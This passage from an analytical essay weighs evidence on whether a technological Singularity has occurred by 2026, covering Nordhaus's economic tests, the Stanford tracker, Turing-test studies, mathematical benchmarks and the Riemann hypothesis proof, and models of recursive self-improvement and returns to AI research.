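Information capital was still a small share of the total. Software rose from 0.7 percent of private fixed assets in 1990 to 1.6 percent in 2012, while computers fell from 0.7 to 0.5 percent. Nordhaus counts this test as positive because the overall share of information capital was rising, but at the 1960 to 2012 rate it would take more than a century to dominate.

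The last test is for gains that official statistics miss. Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, had argued that Silicon Valley was producing an explosion of productivity that nobody knew how to measure. Nordhaus answers that most information technology goes to businesses, so its benefits should show up in what they sell. If a free internet service helps airlines fill their planes, measured productivity in air travel rises even though the service has no price. He looked for such gains in industries outside information technology and found no broad acceleration up to 2014.

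That leaves what consumers buy for themselves, which the 2015 draft puts at about 2.5 percent of GDP. If statisticians underestimate productivity growth in these products by 10 percentage points a year, the error for the whole economy would be 0.025 percent a year, according to the draft. This appears to be a miscalculation, since 2.5 percent of 10 points is 0.25 points. A measurement error of 0.25 points would be a quarter of measured productivity growth, but too small to hide a Singularity.

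### The scoreboard in 2026

Nordhaus hoped his tests would serve as a "running scoreboard", but his results stop at about the time deep learning began to spread. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* continues the idea with monthly updates. It keeps three of the six tests: productivity growth, capital's share of income and information's share of capital. The lab leaves out the elasticity and the hidden gains because they are hard to measure regularly.

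It drops the ratio of capital to output because it is unclear which way the ratio should move. Nordhaus expected capital to rise relative to output, while the lab expects the ratio to fall eventually, as each unit of capital produces more and more. Nordhaus's own equation for the late stage has output per unit of capital (Y/K) rising, which supports the lab's expectation unless statisticians count every improvement in a computer as additional capital. The falling ratio in his data is therefore weaker evidence against a Singularity than his table suggests.

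The lab adds interest rates, energy use and a measure it calls the network-adjusted private capital share. This measure is the fraction of spending on a product, such as a phone, that goes to owners of capital rather than to wages, counting the maker and every supplier behind it. At 100 percent, machines would be making machines with no paid labour at any stage.

To grade an indicator, the lab fits a straight-line trend to data, typically from 1997 to 2019, allowing for ordinary fluctuations. Assuming the trend went flat in 2010, it then simulates thousands of possible later paths and checks where the latest one-year average falls among them. A value at or above the 95th percentile counts as strong evidence of an economic transformation, and one from the 80th to the 95th as mild evidence. A value at or below the 20th percentile counts as contradictory evidence, and anything else is neutral.

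| Grade on 1 July 2026 | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and R&D as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Ten-year real interest rate; information equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and R&D; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output; total factor productivity; labour productivity; growth in energy use; two measures of capital's share along supply chains |
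| Contradictory | None |

The lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation". It graded six of the twelve indicators above neutral, whereas two or three should have scored that high by luck if the indicators had only fluctuated around their 2010 levels. But the lab assumes that trends went flat in 2010, so an indicator that was already rising can earn a strong grade just by continuing to rise. The lab does this deliberately, because it regards a lasting trend as evidence. It notes that both strong indicators are continuing their historical upward trends. Those trends began long before modern AI, so they would probably have continued without a Singularity too, and the two indicators' likelihood ratios are not far above 1.

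The measures of capital's share along supply chains deserve more weight, because those shares would probably change if machines were reproducing themselves. In electronics the share was flat or falling slightly. The highest share in any industry was below its peak earlier this century.

Energy use is a less reliable sign. The lab argues that rapid automation would probably take a lot of energy even if computers became more efficient. But Nordhaus calculated that the energy needed for a computation had fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since ENIAC, a computer of the 1940s, so computing could grow greatly without using much more electricity. Ordinary demand can also increase electricity generation.

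Interest rates are a useful indicator because they can move before growth does. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save now, so borrowers must offer them higher interest. In a common textbook model, the real interest rate equals a small allowance for impatience plus the expected growth of consumption. With an allowance of 1 percent, expected growth of 2 percent gives an interest rate of 3 percent, and expected growth of 20 percent gives 21 percent. Government borrowing can also raise rates. An earlier version of the tracker graded real interest rates neutral. The July update changed the grade to mild and kept the comment that rates were elevated but not decisively outside their historical range.

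Like interest rates, heavy investment in AI is evidence of what investors expect. A company that pays a billion dollars for chips that will be obsolete in five years must expect them to bring in more than 200 million dollars a year. But neither indicator can show that investors' expectations are right. British investors poured money into railways in the 1840s, and many lost it, although the railways transformed the country.

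### Productivity growth in 2025

Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, estimated that US productivity grew by 2.7 percent in 2025. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, reports growth close to zero once productivity is adjusted for utilization, meaning how intensively firms use their existing workers and machines.

These figures can be consistent because they measure different things. Output per hour rises when workers invent a better method, but also when employers give them more equipment or run the existing equipment harder. Suppose output per hour rises by 2.7 percent in a year when capital per hour grows by 4 percent and capital receives 40 percent of income. The extra capital accounts for 1.6 points of the rise. If busier factories and offices account for another 0.8, only 0.3 points are left for better technology and organisation.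 These numbers are invented, but a boom in building data centres could plausibly produce this pattern.

The adjusted figure is the better indicator of whether AI was already making the rest of the economy more efficient in 2025. It is a less direct test of Nordhaus's Singularity, in which much of the growth comes from accumulating better and better computers. Statisticians count faster computers as more capital, so some of that growth would not appear as total factor productivity in the industries that use those computers.

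In a Singularity of this kind, though, output per hour would have to grow much faster than 2.7 percent a year. American productivity growth averaged about that rate for 25 years after the Second World War. Even if AI caused all of the 2025 increase, a single year at that rate would be about as likely under ordinary technological progress as in a Singularity. The Stanford lab graded labour productivity growth neutral in July 2026 because it saw no break from recent levels.

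### How a Singularity could escape the tests

Economic output may lag well behind the technology. Firms have to reorganise their work before a new tool pays off, and Davidson cites a 2017 argument by Brynjolfsson that this can take decades. The economy of 2026 may therefore partly reflect years-old technology. Davidson accepts that some industries should show signs before growth reaches the national accounts, as manufacturing grew much faster than the rest of the economy before the Industrial Revolution noticeably affected GDP. But he is unsure how early such signs appear. Nordhaus's results lowered Davidson's probability of explosive growth (30 percent a year) by 2040, but hardly changed it for the second half of the century. As with the dated list of problems, a lag is a less convincing explanation for missing growth the longer a Singularity is supposed to have been under way.

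GDP also misses some value because it counts goods at their market price. A free map on a phone adds nothing directly, however much people would pay to keep it. Nordhaus replies, following the economic historian Robert Gordon, that statisticians missed even more of the value of earlier inventions such as antibiotics and indoor plumbing. If the error was as large in the past, it can't hide an acceleration now. The Stanford lab is developing an alternative measure, GDP-B, that it hopes to add to its tracker.

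The statistics can also miss things that do have a price. In *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (August 2026), Epoch AI estimated that official figures understate US growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they miss most of the income that the chip designer Nvidia generates in the United States. They miss it because other companies manufacture Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI thinks the gap could widen to 2 points by 2028. An error of that size could seriously mislead someone trying to tell 3 percent growth from 5 percent, but it would not hide growth of 20 percent.

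A more basic difficulty is that real GDP "is not a quantity", as the economist Phil Trammell, who also works on the Stanford tracker, says in an interview on the podcast Epoch After Hours. Statisticians can't add haircuts to computations, so they average the growth rates of different goods, weighted by how much people spend on each. If a good accounts for only 1 percent of spending and its output doubles in a year, total growth rises by about one percentage point. If demand for the good is inelastic, its share of spending falls as it gets cheaper, so its growth counts for less as it becomes more abundant.

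Bottlenecks can hide a real change in what machines can do. In Davidson's example, machines make bread and cheese almost instantly, but a person still has to put the sandwiches together, so sandwiches appear only as fast as that person works. An economy with one essential job that machines can't do could behave the same way. Growth might still surge for a while before the bottleneck limits it. Davidson imagines a future in which most spending eventually goes to human carers, but only after years of explosive growth in everything else.

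A superhuman mind could exist in an economy full of bottlenecks while GDP grew at 3 percent. The Singularity would then have happened by Vinge's definition, but all of Nordhaus's tests might be negative. In the first row of the elasticity table, for example, a hundredfold increase in machine thinking only doubled output.

Nordhaus's projections also assume that change comes gradually. Suppose machines do some fraction of the work on every product, at no cost, and people do the rest. Each worker can produce twice as much as before when machines do half the work, 2.5 times as much at 60 percent, ten times at 90 percent and a hundred times at 99 percent. At 100 percent, labour no longer limits output. Nordhaus makes the same point about aircraft, where going from two pilots to one doubles a pilot's productivity and going from one to none makes it infinite. Someone who had watched the machines'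 share rise from 50 to 60 percent would have seen only modest gains and would have no reason to extrapolate to infinite productivity.

The elasticity in Nordhaus's model could change, from below 1 for AI that helps people do their jobs to far above 1 for AI that can do those jobs alone. Decades of data on the first kind of AI would then provide little evidence about the second. A commenter in the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* similarly complains that Nordhaus relies on a fairly small amount of short-term data and a very opinionated model of technological change.

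However, a sudden jump in capability need not produce a sudden jump in output, because people or robots would still have to build factories and power stations, and customers would have to change their habits. Most of these obstacles slow the economy's response without stopping it, so growth should pick up at some point on the way to 20 percent a year. Another comment in the same discussion points out that acceleration tends to persist, so an economy that is not accelerating now will probably take a while to start. No one could have predicted a threshold in 2026 from the data through 2014, but monthly data might still show acceleration in the years after a threshold.

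These tests can settle whether there has been a Singularity in the economists' sense, and growth is nowhere near 20 percent a year. On Vinge's definition, growth is only a marker. Sustained growth of 20 percent would still be strong evidence of superhuman machines, because it is hard to think of anything else that could cause it in a rich country. Growth of 3 percent is much weaker evidence that such machines don't exist, especially if they could have arrived recently or if people still do some of the essential work.

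## Capability thresholds

A superhuman machine might not show up in economic statistics, so it makes sense to test the machines themselves. According to Live Science, Musk supported the claim of a Singularity in one post by pointing to AI systems that had hacked outside computers and solved open mathematical problems. Whether such feats are enough depends on the threshold, and people have proposed very different ones.

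### What Good's definition requires

Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) describes a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however ...". It isn't obvious whether this means surpassing the average person, the best specialist in each field, or humanity working together, but Good's wording fits the specialists best. A machine that beats any person at whatever that person does must beat the best chess player at chess and the best tax lawyer at tax law, a standard no human has ever met.

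It also matters whether the machine has to win at every activity or only at most of them. Suppose judges give one AI system and its human rivals these invented scores out of 100:

| Activity | AI system | Average adult | Best specialist | Humanity working together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | 97 | 5 | 80 | 90 |
| Writing software | 86 | 5 | 80 | 95 |
| Diagnosing illness | 83 | 10 | 80 | 90 |
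| Writing novels | 60 | 15 | 80 | 82 |
| Running a shop | 30 | 40 | 80 | 85 |

If the system only has to win at most of the five activities, it passes against the average adult, whom it beats at four, and against the best specialist, whom it beats at three. It fails against humanity working together, which it beats only at proving theorems. If it has to win at every activity, it fails all three comparisons, because even the average adult runs a shop better.

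"Far surpass" adds another condition. If a win requires a margin of at least 10 points, the system beats the best specialist only at theorems and no longer satisfies that reading.

Whether a system beats the best specialist at "most" activities also depends on how the judges divide up the activities. A system might beat the best specialist at three activities out of five, but do badly at running a shop. If the judges split running a shop into hiring, buying, pricing and serving customers, and the system does badly at all four, it beats the best specialist at only three activities out of eight.

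Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a threshold called Minimal AGI, which an artificial agent reaches when it can do the kinds of mental work that people can typically do. Digg reported in November 2026 that Legg put the chance of Minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50 percent, with a provisional estimate of 65 percent. His forecast implies that he did not think it had already arrived.

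AI need not reach the thresholds in order, even though minimal AGI sounds like an early step towards Good's machine. The system in the table outperforms the best specialists in three fields, but it would not qualify as a minimal AGI because it can't do something many ordinary people can do. A laboratory could therefore get a great deal of superhuman work out of a machine that was not yet a minimal AGI.

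### The Turing test

In 1950 Alan Turing suggested a game to replace the question of whether machines can think. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, then has to decide which is which.

The best recent controlled result comes from cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen, who ran the game with nearly 500 people. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports that after five minutes of conversation, interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time, more often than they picked the actual humans. The researchers had told the model to play a particular sort of person, and without that instruction its success rate fell to 36 percent.

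Five minutes is short, and Turing set no time limit for the game. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) gave interrogators unlimited time. Games lasted about 14 minutes on average, and interrogators spotted the machine in 36 of 37. But the machine was GPT-4-Turbo, a 2023 model, so the result is weak evidence about the systems of 2026.

Temtsin and colleagues also ran the comparison Turing proposed as the pass mark, in which a man pretends to be a woman. The machine passes if interrogators do no better against it than against him. Interrogators identified the man and the woman correctly in 16 of 37 games, or 43 percent. When the San Diego researchers extended their game to 15 minutes, interrogators identified GPT-5 correctly 41 percent of the time. The two experiments differed in other ways, but the results suggest that newer models would come close to Turing's standard.

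*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), a study in Finland, preregistered the prediction that the local language and culture would reveal a model to the judges. Over 36 games, the judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times, which is no better than guessing.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth told Live Science that the Turing test "is a test of human gullibility rather than machine intelligence". The San Diego results partly support him. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules, passed for human 23 percent of the time. GPT-4o, a far more capable model that was given no persona, did so 21 percent of the time. Bergen thinks the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness", since the successful models passed partly by making mistakes as people do.

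Judges with more time or skill are harder to fool, so passing the Turing test doesn't depend only on their gullibility. But even the strictest version of the test compares a machine with an ordinary person in conversation. A superhuman machine would have to hide most of its abilities to pass, and GPT-4.5 passed without being superhuman. A pass is therefore about as likely without a Singularity as with one, which makes its likelihood ratio close to 1.

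### FrontierMath

Tests of expert knowledge set a higher threshold. Epoch AI built FrontierMath with more than 60 mathematicians in 2024 because models were getting too good at the older mathematics tests. At first the best models solved less than 2 percent of its problems. In July 2025 Epoch AI added Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of them, typically by spending several weeks on research and condensing it into a question whose answer a computer can check.

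The best score on Tier 4 was then about 5 percent, and Epoch AI warned on its website that some of the problems might resist AI for decades. This history comes from *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a report by the Chinese outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). In September 2026, fourteen months after the launch, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 97.6 percent. The model also solved the one problem that no AI had solved before. Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote that problem, said that earlier systems had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution resembled his own.

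Few specialists could solve many Tier 4 problems outside their own field, so on this kind of question AI has probably overtaken any individual mathematician. But every problem on the test already had a known answer. A successor, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), uses 68 open problems from the collection left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, chosen for their interest and difficulty. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, with a budget of 300 dollars per attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none.

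Astra scored 97.6 percent on one set of research-level mathematics problems and 3 percent on another set of 68. Anyone who claimed a Singularity based on the first score would also have to explain the second. But the low score doesn't show that Astra was worse than people, because people had not solved any of the 68 problems.

### The Riemann hypothesis

One advantage of testing a machine on a famous open problem is that it can't have found the answer in its training data. The most famous was the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the prime numbers. Primes thin out as numbers get larger, and a formula estimates how many there are up to any number N. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, implies that the error in this estimate is never much larger than the square root of N.

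Howlett's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* explains that in August 2026 Anthropic's model Claude had made progress only on a question related to the Riemann hypothesis. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a full proof of the hypothesis that he had found with Claude. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that the proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean code, and that the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed it the next day.

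The proof is better evidence than most feats because people had named the threshold in advance, so enthusiasts could not have picked it after seeing the result. *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) cites Yudkowsky's remark that for decades people named this problem more often than any other as a warning sign of dangerously capable AI.

It also bears on the most demanding reading of Good's definition. Generations of mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis in 167 years, so in this one case AI helped to do what humanity working together had not done. But AI did not work alone. Alpöge says he steered the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. This collaboration was far from the intimate link between person and computer that Vinge counted as a route to superhuman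 intelligence.

A threshold named in advance can still turn out to mean less than people expected. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 but could only play chess. The best human players rely on abilities that are also useful elsewhere, so people assumed a machine would need them too. Claude is far more general than Deep Blue, but the proof alone doesn't show how much more.

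Famous successes are also a biased sample. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that "successes are announced and failures are not." Nobody can calculate a success rate without knowing how many attempts were made.

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed how many problems its model had attempted in producing a large batch of mathematical results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model tackled about 4,000 open problems and produced results on 372. It completely solved about 234 of those (63 percent) and solved special cases of another 27 percent. It therefore completely solved about 6 percent of the problems it tackled. Each result took about three hours of ordinary computing on average, and Leech and colleagues rank at least three of them at the level of a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics.

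*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) concludes that AI has become superhuman at finding solutions to open mathematical problems. This seems right. AI solved only six percent of the problems in the set, but that amounts to 234 problems across most areas of mathematics, more than any known mathematician could solve. AI therefore passes Good's threshold for one important activity.

### General relativity from the physics of 1911

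Riemann had already stated his hypothesis, so Alpöge and Claude knew what they had to prove. Scientists often have to find the question as well. Hassabis has proposed a way to test this ability, and The Free Press Journal described the test in October 2026. An AI system would be trained only on what was known in 1911 to see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915.

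The date is well chosen because the relevant facts were known by 1911. Einstein had published special relativity and had noticed that gravity and acceleration feel the same to someone inside a closed box. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit turns 43 seconds of arc a century faster than Newton's theory predicts. A successful system would have to combine these facts and conclude that gravity is the curvature of space and time. Examiners could then check whether its equations accounted for the extra 43 seconds.

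The test could wrongly pass or fail a system. A system might pass by repeating later textbooks that slipped into its training data, or because examiners who know the answer gave it away in their questions. It might fail only because there is too little text from before 1911 to train a capable model, since today's models learn from vastly more writing than Einstein ever read. Even a system that passed fairly would have matched Einstein on only one problem, and it could still fall short of Good's definition, as he did.

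### The Marcus and Brundage tasks

A longer list reduces the risk that everything depends on one unusual skill. On 30 December 2024, Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published a bet on ten tasks. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, had recently left OpenAI and expected rapid progress. In shortened form, the tasks are:

1. Watch a new film, follow its twists, know when to laugh, and answer questions about the characters and their motives.
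2. Do the same for a new novel, including what the author only implies.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries, of the quality of those in *The New York Times*, without inventing facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description or by working with a non-expert.
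7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human involvement.
8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays on the same terms.
9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries on the same terms.
10. Convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

Marcus gives 2,000 dollars to charity if AI can do eight of these tasks by the end of 2027, and Brundage gives 20,000 if it can't. A panel of judges decides. Developers may adapt a system to a task, but they can't use ten completely separate systems, and each task is limited to around a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work.

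*2025 in AI predictions* records Marcus's prediction that no single system would manage more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. In July 2026, Marcus wrote that current AI could do "no more than two", without saying which.

That count now looks too low. The clearest case is task 10, which Marcus and Brundage later amended to specify 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, all of which the AI has to convert successfully. Other results show that this is within reach, even if nobody has run that exact trial. Voss (2026) notes in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Riemann Hypothesis Proof Using Claude* that Anthropic has produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, one of the most intricate proofs of the twentieth century. OpenAI's October release included complete Lean proofs for 42 percent of its 372 results.

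AI may also have passed task 4. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small, unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. In late July the best model scored 30 percent on it. By September OpenAI had reported 99.9 percent for GPT-6 Astra, which also needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 percent of the levels. Outside testers, who did not use OpenAI's software settings, got a score of 63 percent, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The games are also much simpler than most games that people buy.

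Task 9 is the hardest to judge. There is no Nobel Prize for mathematics, but a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is surely of that calibre. Alpöge's guidance probably counts as more than "little" human involvement. The best of OpenAI's October results may have needed less guidance, so a judge would have to decide whether any of them shifted a paradigm.

The evidence on the remaining tasks is thinner. A manager at the legal AI company Harvey praised Astra's legal work in OpenAI's launch announcement, but a customer's praise doesn't show that Astra never invents a case. On OpenAI's own tests of moving databases between systems, Astra succeeded 64 percent of the time, which is too low to meet task 6's requirement of doing the work "reliably". Whether a book deserves a Pulitzer is a matter of taste.

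If the judges accepted tasks 4, 9 and 10, the count would be between three and five, depending on how many of Marcus's two were among them. Brundage still needs eight of the ten, so if machines can't write prizewinning books or screenplays, they have to pass every other task.

### Why a list fixed in advance is better

A list like this fixes much of what is wrong with the solved-problems test. A system could pass all ten tasks, but no world with people in it could pass the version of that test that requires no problems to remain. The list also stays the same as new problems arise, because two people wrote it down in December 2024 and either of them can lose on those terms.

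The list also gives much quicker answers than a list of the world's problems. A superhuman machine might need decades of experiments to cure ageing, but it could write a legal brief in an afternoon. Failure on the list is therefore useful evidence that no such machine exists. Suppose the chance of AI failing to do eight of the tasks is 1 percent if Good's machine exists, perhaps because its owner is hiding it, and 80 percent if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio for a failure is then 1/80, so someone who started at even odds that the machine exists would end at a probability of about 1 percent. Learning that people still get cancer would barely change that person's initial estimate.

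A pass would be weaker evidence. On the same invented figures, it would have a likelihood ratio of about 5, which would raise a probability of 50 percent to 83 percent. A system could do everything on the list without far surpassing anyone, because the first four tasks require only what ordinary adults can do, and the hardest require it to match the best people. Marcus and Brundage agreed that eight passes would be strong evidence of general intelligence, but they never intended the list as a test for a Singularity, which Marcus regards as a further step.

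### How a fixed list can mislead

A test stops being useful once the best systems get nearly everything right. Tier 4 of FrontierMath could separate good models from better ones for a little over a year. Now a system slightly better than GPT-6 Astra and one a thousand times better would both score close to 100 percent, so the test can't show whether a machine *far* surpasses people. Open problems don't have this ceiling, but nobody knows beforehand how hard they are. (How badly forecasters misjudged such tests belongs to the discussion of foresight.)

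People may also change the threshold, sometimes reasonably. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems in Tier 4 and removed seven, after OpenAI found more errors than expected. Marcus and Brundage made task 10 easier after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about it. But Seth points out that the Turing test has been a "moving benchmark", because it takes more to convince people as they get used to machines.

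The threshold can also move down. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said in 2026 that AGI had already been achieved. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we're to AGI* that Huang had in mind an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the chance of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero.

Developers can also prepare a model for a test they know about, sometimes unintentionally. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen some of these flaws during training, so it built a new version from flaws discovered in the previous three months. Astra's score fell to 39 percent, and the score of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 78.5 to 5.5 percent. The new flaws may have been harder to exploit, but memorization probably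 explains part of the drop.

The most serious weakness is that people tend to choose tasks they can grade. A computer must be able to check every FrontierMath answer. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, partly to keep their bet from depending on robotics. Much work is also hard to grade because the goal is vague, other people keep changing their minds, and nobody knows for months whether a decision was right.

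AI does worse at messy work than at clean tasks. Astra scored 41 percent on AutomationBench, a test of office tasks, around the time it was completing Tier 4. The podcaster Rob Wiblin (2026) reviewed the evidence in July, including experiments in which AI managers ran a real café and a shop and had to deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. He considers the gap between clean and messy work one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. AI could pass a list of mainly clean tasks and still lose money running a café.

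### Must a Singularity be good at everything?

Researchers call this unevenness "jagged" ability. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in a spring 2026 interview that AGI would arrive within a couple of years. He expected it to still be jagged, but with even its weakest performance good enough for almost any intellectual task on a computer. Marcus thinks the problem is structural. In a talk that Buntz quotes, he argued that language models have always had trouble with things unlike their training data, and that more data won't fix this.

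Seth thinks that AI with uneven abilities does not amount to a Singularity. He told Live Science that the Singularity "has got to be good at everything and change everything", and that being very good at a large number of things is not enough. Marcus likewise reads Good as requiring a machine that can do anything an expert can do, and much more. On that reading, there has been no Singularity, and advances in mathematics alone would not change that.

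People who require a machine to surpass humans at every intellectual activity can cite the word "all" in Good's definition. But if they take it literally, they face the same difficulty as people who require the end of all problems, because a critic can always find one more activity. A machine that had transformed medicine, physics and engineering would fail the test if its screenplays were second-rate. Accepting Bostrom's phrase "practically every field" would avoid this, but somebody would then have to decide which fields a machine may be bad at.

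Bauschard argues that all-round ability is unnecessary. On this view, AI now produces new knowledge, people use some of that knowledge to build better AI, and this loop is what "Singularity" always meant. Good's argument partly supports this view. He defined his machine as superior in every intellectual activity, but his argument relies only on its superiority at designing machines. A machine that surpassed every engineer at designing AI could still start an intelligence explosion even if it could not write a novel or run a café.

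Superiority in mathematics would not be enough for this, however. Lean can tell a researcher whether a proof is correct, but no program can tell her which experiment is worth a month of computing time, or whether a surprising result is a discovery or a mistake. The AI-designed evaluations that METR's staff rejected are an example, since designing evaluations is an ordinary part of AI research. If much of the research is messy, a system that excels only at clean tasks will keep needing people. (How much of the work AI already does is a question for the next section.)

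The two sides may be describing different stages of the same process. If machines surpassed people at all of AI research, they could work on their own weaknesses, and their abilities should become less uneven. Superiority in research would then mark the beginning of the Singularity, and Seth's condition would mark its completion. Bauschard's view would fail if AI took over the research and, several years later, still couldn't run a café, because the self-improvement loop would then be much weaker than an intelligence explosion requires.

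## Improvement that sustains itself

Good expected an ultraintelligent machine to set off runaway improvement by designing better machines, but either could arise without the other. Yudkowsky's Intelligence Explosion school treats self-sustaining improvement as the criterion for a Singularity, so such improvement needs a separate test.

### Four stages

People use "recursive self-improvement" for any repeating process in which AI systems help to create more capable ones. The phrase covers at least four stages:

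- Assistance: researchers use AI as a tool, for example to find a bug.
- Automated coding: AI writes most of the code, while people decide what to build and check the results.
- Automated research: AI chooses the experiments, runs them and interprets them with little human steering.
- Runaway: each gain in AI's ability produces a larger gain, or an equal gain in less time.

As research moves from assisted to automated, people do less of the work. The pace of improvement doesn't automatically run away as a result, even when people do none of the work.

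Suppose that AI runs all of a laboratory's research and makes a discovery that raises its own research ability by 10 percent. That leads to further gains of 8 percent, then 6.4 percent, with each gain four fifths of the one before. Ability levels off about 63 percent above where it started, however long the process continues. If every gain is instead 10 percent and takes equally long, ability grows exponentially. An intelligence explosion occurs only if the gains get larger or come faster and faster.

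### The bottleneck in research

Automated coding speeds up research much less than it speeds up coding. Suppose a project needs five days of coding and five days of other work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. If AI makes coding ten times faster, coding takes half a day and the project takes 5.5 days instead of 10, which is 1.8 times faster. Even instantaneous coding would only make the project twice as fast, because the other work would still take five days.

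This assumes that researchers go on working in the same way. When coding becomes much faster, they can write a quick program to test an idea they would once have thought about for a day. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, allows for some of this substitution by using an elasticity of 0.61 between research tasks. With that elasticity, the tenfold gain in coding makes research about 2.5 times faster, and instantaneous coding makes it 5.9 times faster. That ceiling rises only when AI takes over more of the other tasks.

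If AI took over all AI research and development, the number of researchers would depend on computing power instead of hiring. Leading developers employ thousands of researchers. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that a single leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, once AI reached expert level at today's running costs.

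### Returns to research

Even millions of automated researchers would face diminishing returns. Researchers can find each idea only once, and they tend to find the easy ones first. AI researchers, for example, have already removed duplicated text from their training data and worked out how large a model should be for a given amount of computing. Progress accelerates only if better AI adds research capacity faster than new ideas get harder to find.

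Economists express this balance as the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If r is 1, doubling the research makes the software twice as efficient, so the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers, just enough to achieve the next doubling in the same time. The next doubling comes sooner if r is above 1 and later if it is below 1.

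In the simplest version of the model, AI does all the research, the supply of chips is fixed, and researchers never duplicate each other's work. The feedback exponent p, which determines whether growth is exponential or reaches infinity in finite time, is then 2 − 1/r. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes a year.

| Returns (r) | Feedback exponent (p) | Time for the fifth doubling |
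|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 24 months |
| 1 | 1 | 12 months |
| 1.2 | 1.17 | 7.6 months |
| 1.9 | 1.47 | 3.2 months |

A loop with r below 1 slows down, but it can still look like an explosion for years. Suppose that software efficiency doubles once a year until AI takes over the research, and that the takeover immediately makes progress ten times faster. If r is 0.8, the pace starts to fall at once but takes about five years to return to one doubling a year. By then the software is 10,000 times as efficient as at the takeover, compared with about 36 times at the old pace. Someone who measured progress in the first year would see the acceleration and might wrongly conclude that it was sustaining itself.

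### Estimates of the returns

Two 2025 papers from the research group Forethought put r at the centre of the debate over a "software intelligence explosion", one that needs no additional chips. Both papers ask what would happen after AI had taken over all AI research. Eth and Davidson estimated that r is between 1 and 4. Davidson and Houlden's central estimate was 1.2, and they thought it about 60 percent likely that progress would keep accelerating after the initial jump, at least for a while. Tadepalli compares these estimates with others:

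| Estimate | Evidence from | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several domains | | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Cost of running models, mainly | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

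Most of the central values are above 1, but only one range is entirely above 1. According to Chan and colleagues, if r stayed at the levels Ho and Whitfill found and nothing else slowed it down, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill caution that their estimates fall on both sides of 1 and that the measures of research input and resulting progress are very imperfect. It is also unclear where past progress came from. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of it may be due to better data, and that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a few changes that help most at larger scale. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips might not be able to repeat gains of that kind.

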